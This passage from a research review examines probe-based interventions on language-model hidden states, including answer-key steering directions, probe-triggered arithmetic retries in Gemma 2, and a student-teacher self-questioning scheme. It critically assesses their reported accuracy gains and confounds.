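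Question difficulty could explain more of the probe's performance, because the AUROCs pool hidden states from all the questions in a task. Nearly every question has both successful and failed patches, so the researchers could have compared states within the same question, but they don't report this. They also don't test the most practical use of the probe, which is using it to choose one patch per question without the answer key.

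Instead, they built a separate direction for each question:

d ∝ c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

Here c⁺ is the average of the question's successful states and c⁻ the average of its failed ones. Rotating the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along d before the model answered raised mean accuracy from 46 to 85 per cent for Llama and from 52 to 86 per cent for Qwen. With step-by-step reasoning, the models reached 69 and 77 per cent. The answers after rotation averaged 19 tokens, about a tenth of the usual length.

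These gains depend on the answer key, which determines which states count as successful. In 22 of the 25 tasks, the model chooses from fixed options, so the direction could simply encode the correct option. If the right answer is "True", the successful states are those that make the model write "True", and many of the failed ones make it write "False". The difference between their averages may be little more than a push towards "True". Llama's results on true-or-false Boolean expressions fit this explanation. It scored perfectly with only three tokens per answer, and steering it towards the failed average gave 7 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. On GSM8K, which has no fixed options, the directions gave 86 per cent accuracy for Llama and 83 per cent for Qwen, compared with 85 and 90 per cent for ordinary reasoning.

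Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task removed the overall gain, leaving mean accuracy at 46 per cent for Llama and 50 per cent for Qwen. On GSM8K, however, the averaged direction raised Llama's accuracy from 9 to 32 per cent, perhaps because it led the model to write out the calculation. The researchers also trained a model to predict each question's direction from its direct prompt, without the answer key, but the predicted directions did not improve accuracy. They present the directions as evidence of what the hidden states can reach and as possible training data, rather than as a working method for new questions.

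### Asking the model to redo one step

A probe's output can also trigger a request for the model to try again, without changing the hidden states. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tried this with Gemma 2 2B in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They first gave the model three-digit additions and read its hidden state at the equals sign, before it wrote the sum. In the last layers, probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum more than 90 per cent of the time, on data in which half of the model's answers were wrong. Logistic regression with one set of weights per digit worked about as well as a small neural network. A single weighted sum trained to output the digit's value did badly, probably because the model represents digits in a circle rather than along a line.

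Sun and colleagues then trained a small neural network on these additions to detect errors, and applied it to 685 steps from GSM8K solutions that involve only addition. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. After each flagged step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the sum. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8 per cent). Four of the five messages left all 22 right steps unchanged, and the fifth, which was the most strongly worded, led the model to get one of them wrong.

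The low rate of harm may not hold in normal use. About half of the steps in the test were wrong, so most of the flags were justified. If only 5 per cent of steps were wrong, the same detector would flag roughly 26 wrong and 60 right steps in every 1,000. Redoing them would correct about three errors, but it could also spoil as many as eight right steps. None of the 22 right steps redone in the test was spoiled, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of harm of up to 13 per cent. The experiment also didn't compare the warning message with simply resampling the flagged steps, so it doesn't show that the message itself helps.

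### Letting the model ask its own questions

*What Am I Missing?* tests a more elaborate way of reconsidering. A "student" model pauses while solving a math problem and writes several questions about its reasoning. A probe, which is a small neural network rather than a linear probe, uses the student's hidden states before and after each question to predict how often the student would finish with the right answer. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the software sends the question with the highest prediction to a "teacher", and the student uses the reply to rewrite the current step. In most experiments, the same model plays both roles.

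The most selective version intervened only when a separate model also gave the step a low score. Across four models and three sets of problems, it intervened in 539 of 3,839 cases. The researchers grouped these by the majority answer in five samples drawn without the intervention. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of right answers.

| Samples that gave the majority answer | Majority right: cases | Change | Majority wrong: cases | Change |
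|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 of 5 | 30 | +4.7 | 168 | +5.6 |
| 3 of 5 | 39 | +2.6 | 45 | +6.2 |
| 4 of 5 | 58 | −5.5 | 36 | +8.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 135 | −13.8 | 28 | +19.3 |

Weighted by the number of cases, the share of right answers rose by 7.4 points where the majority had been wrong and fell by 7.4 points where it had been right. The net gain was 0.2 points. When the software checked at fixed intervals instead, the intervention lowered accuracy by 1.3 points in the cases it changed.

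Some of this movement would happen without any intervention. If a model solves a problem 90 per cent of the time, all five samples will be right in 59 per cent of tests, and new samples will then average 90 per cent, which looks like a 10-point drop. A problem on which all five samples were wrong can only stay the same or improve. Drawing five fresh samples without the intervention would show how much of the harm and rescue happens anyway.

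One reason for the small net effect may be that the teacher seems to have rarely corrected the student. On MATH-500, a simple text search classed 3 to 6 per cent of the teacher's replies as corrections and 22 to 25 per cent as confirmations of what the student had written. A better teacher didn't reliably help. With checks at fixed intervals, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than when it answered its own questions.
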